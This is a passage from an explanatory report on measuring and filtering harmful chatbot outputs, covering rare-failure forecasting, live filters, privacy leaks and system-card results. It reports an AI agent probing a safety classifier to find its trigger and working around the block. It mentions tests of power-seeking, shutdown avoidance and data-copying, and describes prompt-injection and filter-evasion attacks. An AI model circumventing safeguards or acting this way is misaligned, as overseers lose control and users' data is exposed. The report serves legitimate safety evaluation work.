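This approach requires completions from the model but not access to its weights, so an outside auditor could use it if the provider lets the model continue a partial reply. It also requires a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to the failure. Yang and colleagues report that it found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵ in their tests, though they were comparing it with their own method.

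Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, vary the prompt instead of the completion. They estimate the chance that a randomly drawn prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. This estimate is closer to an overall failure rate, but it covers only one token and uses prompts from an artificial source.

| Work | What it estimates | What varies |
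|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | Chance that a completion of one prompt shows a given behaviour | The completion |
| Dorman and colleagues | Spread of a score over the completions of one prompt | The completion |
| Wu and Hilton | Chance that a random prompt makes one token the most likely | The prompt |
| Jones, Tong and colleagues | Highest elicitation probabilities among many prompts | Both |

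### Forecasting from the worst prompts

An auditor who has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts still has to estimate how often failures will occur across the millions of prompts that people will send. Most failures may come from prompts too unusual to appear among the 1,000, so averaging the measured probabilities isn't enough. Jones and colleagues therefore look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows, and assume that this trend will continue.

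They first turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

s = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(s) be the share of prompts that score above *s*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, says that for many kinds of data the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line once *s* is high enough:

log S(s) ≈ a × s + b

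The slope *a* is negative, since higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) is 1/n. Putting this into the line gives:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The auditor fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, chooses a larger *n*, and turns the result back into a probability:

p = e^(−e^(−Q(n)))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above e⁻¹⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above e⁻⁸. Ten times as many prompts has halved −log p, and on a straight line it will halve again with every further factor of ten:

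| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 | 1 in 3 |

An auditor who drew one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failure. Even averaging the 1,000 measured probabilities would give an estimate of about 0.4 failures per million messages. The forecast line implies about nine per million, most of them from prompts rarer than any in the test.

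The same line also gives the share of prompts that fail more often than some threshold, such as half the time. It gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* messages too, if the auditor draws elicitation probabilities from the test results and the forecast tail.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models from 2024. A red-team model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and the researchers measured the probability that the target model would reply with a specific sentence of instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

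The new method's forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The baseline underestimated the risk in 72% of cases and the new method in 34%. Overestimating is usually safer for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

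The errors varied widely around this average. The researchers also report that 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests with 100 prompts to 1.3 in tests with 1,000.

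The method did better at forecasting the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a threshold. Here the researchers measured the probability of a key word in the instructions, and the method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline.

In a smaller test, they drew 100 to 500 replies to each prompt and counted how many contained the key word, which is closer to what an auditor would do. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the probabilities in this test were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors.

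None of these tests involved toxic or private-information outputs. The only other behaviours Jones and colleagues tested were choosing to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy data elsewhere, all in multiple-choice questions. The mathematics is the same for every behaviour, but whether the highest scores follow a straight line depends on the behaviour.

An auditor can also use the forecasts to plan a search. Jones and colleagues had to choose between many prompts from a cheap red-team model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave them the better option in 63% of cases, not much more than the 54% from making the same choice every time. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

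Measuring 1,000 elicitation probabilities by plain sampling takes a lot of compute, which importance sampling could reduce. Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with their own estimates. They split their 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and, with 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every request had rewordings in both groups.

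### What can make the estimates wrong

All these methods depend on the judge that decides which completions are failures. False alarms are especially damaging in importance sampling, because harmless completions have much larger weights than real failures. In the ladder example, each harmless completion has a weight of 1.25. If the judge wrongly flagged just one of the 400 harmless completions, it would add 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.0001, making the result 26 times the correct value. The auditor has only about 100 flagged completions to read, and can start with those that have the largest weights.

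A judge that misses failures makes the estimate too low, and drawing more samples does not correct this. If the judge detects swear words but not polite contempt, for example, the audit estimates only the probability of swearing.

Forecasts also need test prompts that resemble real use. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the public's prompts come from the same source, and in their experiments one model wrote both. Real users' prompts differ from a red-team model's, and attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The assumption looks fragile given the rewording results, in which a slight change of style can raise an elicitation probability from one in millions to more than one in four. Using prompts from a trial release would reduce this problem, as it does for the 3/m bound.

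The last assumption is that the line stays straight well beyond the test. Extreme value theory allows three shapes for the highest values, and only one of them gives this line. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as its training grows. In the tests where they sampled replies, many but not all of the behaviours followed the line. Their forecasts were for groups of prompts at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting one day of ChatGPT's traffic from 1,000 test prompts would require a factor of 2.5 million.

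Memorised personal data could break this assumption more easily than insults could. Many prompts make an insult slightly more likely and a few make it much more likely, so the probabilities may well rise smoothly. A memorised phone number may have almost no chance of appearing until somebody types the words that precede it in the training data, and then appear every time. If one prompt in 50,000 is like this, a test of 1,000 has a 98% chance of including none, and an auditor could not detect it from the scores of the other prompts. An auditor worried about such numbers should test the training documents directly rather than rely on a forecast.

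## Detecting failures in systems already in use

Tests before release miss some failures, so developers also check a model's replies while people are using it. They can block a bad reply before anyone reads it and search past conversations for failures nobody expected.

### What happens to a live reply

Take the man who asks the plumbing firm's chatbot for Dana Whitlock's address and says he is an old friend. The firm has several chances to stop the disclosure:

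1. A filter checks the man's prompt and can refuse it before the model starts writing.
2. The software checks any records or web pages it fetches before adding them to the prompt.
3. The model itself can decline to answer.
4. Another filter checks the reply.
5. If that filter objects, the software blocks the reply, removes the address or sends the request to a different model.
6. The software logs the conversation so that people or another model can review it later.

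A product may use only some of these steps. Anthropic and its search provider, for example, take the second step by acting against web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A prompt filter alone will miss some failures, because polite prompts sometimes get abusive replies.

Running a large model over every conversation is expensive, so some developers filter in two stages. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes such a filter for cyberattacks. A probe reads the model's internal numerical values in all traffic and picks out the conversations about cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines them and decides what to block, partly based on the probe's verdict. Anthropic reports that its classifiers scored at the top of the scale on its own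 test of how many harmful examples they catch.

That result covers cyberattacks, and a filter for insults or addresses may not work as well. Two stages can also miss more failures than a single stage, because the second checks only what the first flags. If each stage catches 95% of the failures it checks, together they catch about 90%.

On most interfaces, a request that Fable 5.1's filter flags goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can introduce its own faults. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 with the same fallback behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, though it still judged the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable. That reasoning applies to cyberattacks but not to leaks of home addresses, since even a weak model can copy an address out of a customer record.

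### Checking text as it appears

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the end makes the user wait too, so some filters check each sentence. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the total time. If a reply has *N* tokens and *M* sentences, the model writes *v* tokens per second, and each check takes *D* seconds, the total is:

One check at the end: N/v + D

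A check after each sentence, with the model paused: N/v + M × D

A check after each sentence, while the model keeps writing: N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D

Here Δ is the extra wait when a check takes longer than writing the next sentence. It equals D − N/(M × v), or zero if that is negative.

The average reply in the *SentGuard* tests had 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. For a model that writes 50 tokens per second, this gives:

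| When the filter checks | First sentence appears after | Whole reply appears after |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |
| After each sentence, model paused | 0.24 seconds | 3.78 seconds |
| After each sentence, model keeps writing | 0.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |

With the last method, the filter adds 36 milliseconds, which no user would notice. But these are calculations from replayed replies, and a busy server could take longer.

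Other filters check every token. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one, called SCM, that can stop a reply at the first token it flags or wait until it has flagged *k* tokens. Waiting reduces false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless tokens, independently each time, it would interrupt about 15% of harmless 160-token replies with *k* at 1, but only about 1% with *k* at 2. But waiting also means the user may already have read a house number by the time the filter flags the street.

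Some of these filters stop replies before anything unsafe appears. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies. SCM and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard often stopped the reply before that token, while the researchers' own filter usually stopped near it. The researchers suspect that the other two filters react to keywords.

But a filter that stops a reply early could also be correctly predicting that the reply will become unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter designed to do this. The *NExT-Guard* timing test can't distinguish prediction from overreaction, because it used replies that did contain unsafe text. Telling them apart would require also testing harmless replies with similar openings. *Predict, Don't React* includes a test on harmless replies that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

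### Auditing or filtering

Jones and colleagues, who built the ARCA search method, give several reasons to audit a model for bad replies before release, even if the developer has a program that could recognise and block them as they occur.

When a live filter raises a false alarm, it blocks a harmless reply. These false alarms also affect some users more than others. People who write in African American English, for example, could lose more harmless replies.

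In some uses, a model can't pause for a filter or refuse to answer. For example, a model that steers a robot may have to keep giving good instructions while the robot is moving. Auditing also lets a developer use a slow, expensive judge once before release instead of on every reply.

An audit can also help with failures that the classifier doesn't detect. Suppose a model insults people in 100 different ways and the classifier detects 60 of them. A filter that uses the classifier would let the other 40 through. An auditor who finds some of the 60 may realise that the model is generally rude, and the developer can then retrain it to be more polite, which might remove the other 40 too.

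This last argument depends on how the developer repairs the model. Training it to avoid only the insults the auditor found would achieve little more than a filter. The argument about delay is also weaker for chatbots now that some checks take 36 milliseconds, but it still holds for robots.

The best argument for filters is that they work on any prompt. If one ChatGPT reply in a million were bad, a filter with a 90% catch rate would stop 2,250 of the 2,500 bad replies each day, including replies to prompts no auditor would have thought of. But if it wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless replies, it would also block 2.5 million of them a day, more than 1,000 for every bad reply it stopped. A live filter therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than an audit does. Jones and colleagues argue convincingly for auditing even when a good classifier exists, but not for doing without filters.

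A newer weakness of filters is that a model acting as an agent that can run programs can find ways around them. During Anthropic's internal use, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of Claude Opus 5. The model ran the classifier on parts of the text until it found the trigger, then worked around the block. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

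### Why blocking exact copies isn't enough

A developer that holds the training data can check each reply against it and block any exact copy. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy, but the model still leaked training data. Asking for the text in a slightly different style got past the filter. Sometimes the original prompt also worked, because the model produced a near-copy without being asked for one.

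An exact-match filter can miss private information when a model changes the wording or formatting. If the training data contains "Dana Whitlock lives at 14 Mill Lane", the filter would miss the same sentence in capital letters, or "Ms Whitlock's house is number 14, Mill Lane", even though both would still tell someone where she lives.

Choosing a filter's minimum match length is also difficult. A filter that blocks only matches of 50 words or more would miss a phone number, but one that blocks any three-word match would block much of ordinary English.

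Newer methods avoid some of these problems. Detectors such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter don't depend on an exact match, but they still miss many addresses. A language model can screen questions for attempts to obtain personal data, though less reliably in some languages. Training with differential privacy makes near-copies less likely, but it can't protect customer records that the software adds to the prompt. Those records still need a filter or strict limits on what the chatbot can look up.

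### Learning from real conversations

Developers can turn past failures into tests for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representing difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

A developer can also test a new filter by replaying old conversations. Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those about fixing a known flaw. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. A developer could likewise replay harmless conversations that mention addresses to measure how often a new privacy filter would interfere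 with legitimate work, such as a plumber's.

Replaying a long conversation on a new model is less reliable because the user's second message was a response to the old model's first reply and may make no sense after a different one. One solution is to keep the original conversation up to some point and judge only the new model's next reply, but this can't show how the conversation would have continued with the new model.

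OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The test was large, but programmers at an AI company are unlikely to provoke many toxic replies or ask for much private information, such as home addresses.

User reports can reveal failures that the developer's software doesn't detect. Anthropic relies on both user reports and software in Europe, according to its transparency report. But user reports miss many disclosures of addresses, because the person harmed is often not the user. Some of these failures come out only through journalists, complaints to regulators, or public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Such collections help identify types of failure to test for, but they can't show how often a failure happens, because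 they depend on somebody noticing and publicizing it.

Figures on banned accounts are even less informative about a model's failures. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). It bans accounts for breaking its rules, so these figures mainly measure what users did. The number of appeals doesn't show how many bans were mistakes, since some wrongly banned users may have left without appealing.

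### Searching private conversations for private data

To find out whether a chatbot has disclosed personal data, a developer has to search conversations that contain personal data. Under the GDPR, storing or searching these conversations counts as processing that data, even if no person reads them. Users may also have told the chatbot about an illness or a divorce without expecting the company's staff to read what they wrote.

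One solution is to show staff only summaries of many conversations. Anthropic says it used a privacy-preserving aggregation method to study traffic about finding software flaws. Typically, a language model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups above a minimum size.

The minimum group size protects individuals but hides rare failures. With a minimum of 100 conversations, staff would never see that a chatbot had once given out Dana's address. They might notice 500 disclosures of different people's addresses if the software grouped those conversations together. Aggregation is therefore a good way to find common problems but not one-in-a-million ones.

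To find rare failures, people or software must examine individual conversations. A developer can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by having software flag suspicious replies, showing a few authorised reviewers only the flagged passages, and recording who looked at them. Software can also compare an address in a reply with the firm's customer records and report only whether they match, so the reviewer doesn't need to see the address.

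User reports also create a privacy risk. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. If someone reports that a chatbot disclosed an address, the report contains the address. Unless the developer removes it, they could train the next model on the information the user was trying to protect. Anthropic says it cleans its training data with methods that include deduplication and classification, but deduplication wouldn't remove an address that appeared in only one report.

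### What system cards report

Anthropic tests its models with harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless requests concern sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. "API" here means the model alone, with no standing instructions, while claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chatbot:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
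|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic ran these tests on Fable 5.1 without its live filters, so fewer harmful replies should reach users than the table suggests. But the filters would probably also block some harmless requests.

The totals combine all 16 areas, so they don't show how often a model writes hate speech or helps with harassment. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. The test measures whether a model helps users who ask for something harmful, not how often it insults a user who asked about travel or adds a stranger's phone number to an ordinary answer.

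Anthropic's staff also read transcripts from each policy area. In tests on hateful content and violent extremism, they found that Claude Opus 5 answered extremist claims with relevant law or research more often than Opus 4.8 did. It tended to fail when a user presented the request as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Compared with its predecessor, Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when a user called the request an academic or historical exercise, and it did worse in long conversations about tracking and surveillance when it had no standing instructions.

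The test most relevant to personal data gave models control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks, some involving surveillance or collecting people's data without permission. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each refused 79.5%, Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 without the extra filters, refused 87.5%. With only 112 tasks, a difference of three points could easily be chance. Other tasks involved spreading harmful content and large-scale abuse, so we can't tell how many of the failures involved personal data.

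Attackers can also make an agent disclose its user's data by hiding instructions in an email or web page. On a test from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. The figure was 24.4% when Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen. Not every successful attack disclosed private data, but these figures are a better guide to that danger than the refusal rates.

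OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests except the one for hateful requests that combine text and images. It reports a small decline on that test, which it says was not statistically significant. The decline may be due to chance, but a small real decline is still possible.

### What outsiders can't check

Anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot and count the bad replies, as Dupré did with Grok. But outsiders can't see the logs, which replies the chatbot's filters blocked, or how many of the blocked replies were harmless. They also can't rerun a private test such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks to check the published scores.

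The developer can change such a test between reports. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 handled 98.51% of harmful requests safely on claude.ai. In the later card for Fable 5.1, the figure for the same model was 99.54%. Anthropic attributes this drop of more than two thirds in the failure rate to routine updates to the evaluation. A reader who compared the old figure for Fable 5 with the figure for Fable 5.1 would have seen a large improvement, even though the two models did equally well on the updated test.

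Developers also choose which models play the user and judge the replies. For long conversations, Anthropic's experts write a description of a user, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, another Claude model grades the answers. Using models in these roles makes large tests affordable, but an outsider without the transcripts can't check for blind spots the models share.

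Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where OpenAI planned to publish updated scores for its models after release. The updates would show changes that a card published at launch can't, but the scores would still come from OpenAI's own tests.

### Repairs and how long they last

The quickest repair is to change the model's standing instructions. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of harmful requests without instructions and on 0.5% with the instructions used on claude.ai. But a company that builds its own product on the API doesn't get those instructions automatically.

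The underlying fault can also persist from one model to the next. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes gave too much practical detail about illegal drugs while trying to reduce harm, and noted that earlier models had done the same. Fable 5.1 had the same problem in September. The instructions on claude.ai reduced it in both models. This is good evidence that instructions can suppress a fault for several releases without removing it, though this fault wasn't abuse or a privacy leak.

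Retraining can be more thorough, but the developer then has to test more than the prompts that revealed the failure. OpenAI checks new models against old attacks. It also has a fixed set of tests for attacks on safeguards, in which half the prompts come from an attacking model that it didn't use to create training data. If a model resists the attacker used in training but not the other one, it has probably learned to recognise particular attacks. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra across these tests.

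Attackers can adapt to a repair. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts worked against Haiku 4.5 and less than 0.1% worked against Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic's test doesn't show how well an attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 itself would do.

Requests to delete personal data are harder to satisfy. If Dana asks the developer of a public chatbot to stop it from giving out her address, the developer can remove the address from the training data for future models, but the current model may still output it. Training a model to suppress information it has already learned is unreliable, since Schwarzschild and colleagues used short prompts to extract answers that such training was supposed to remove.

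The developer could instead filter her address out of every reply, which would require keeping a record of the address she wanted deleted. It could store a scrambled code computed from the address instead, but a simple code for "14 Mill Lane" wouldn't match "14 Mill Ln". Blocking every reply that contains her name would be more reliable, but it would also block harmless replies about other people named Dana Whitlock.
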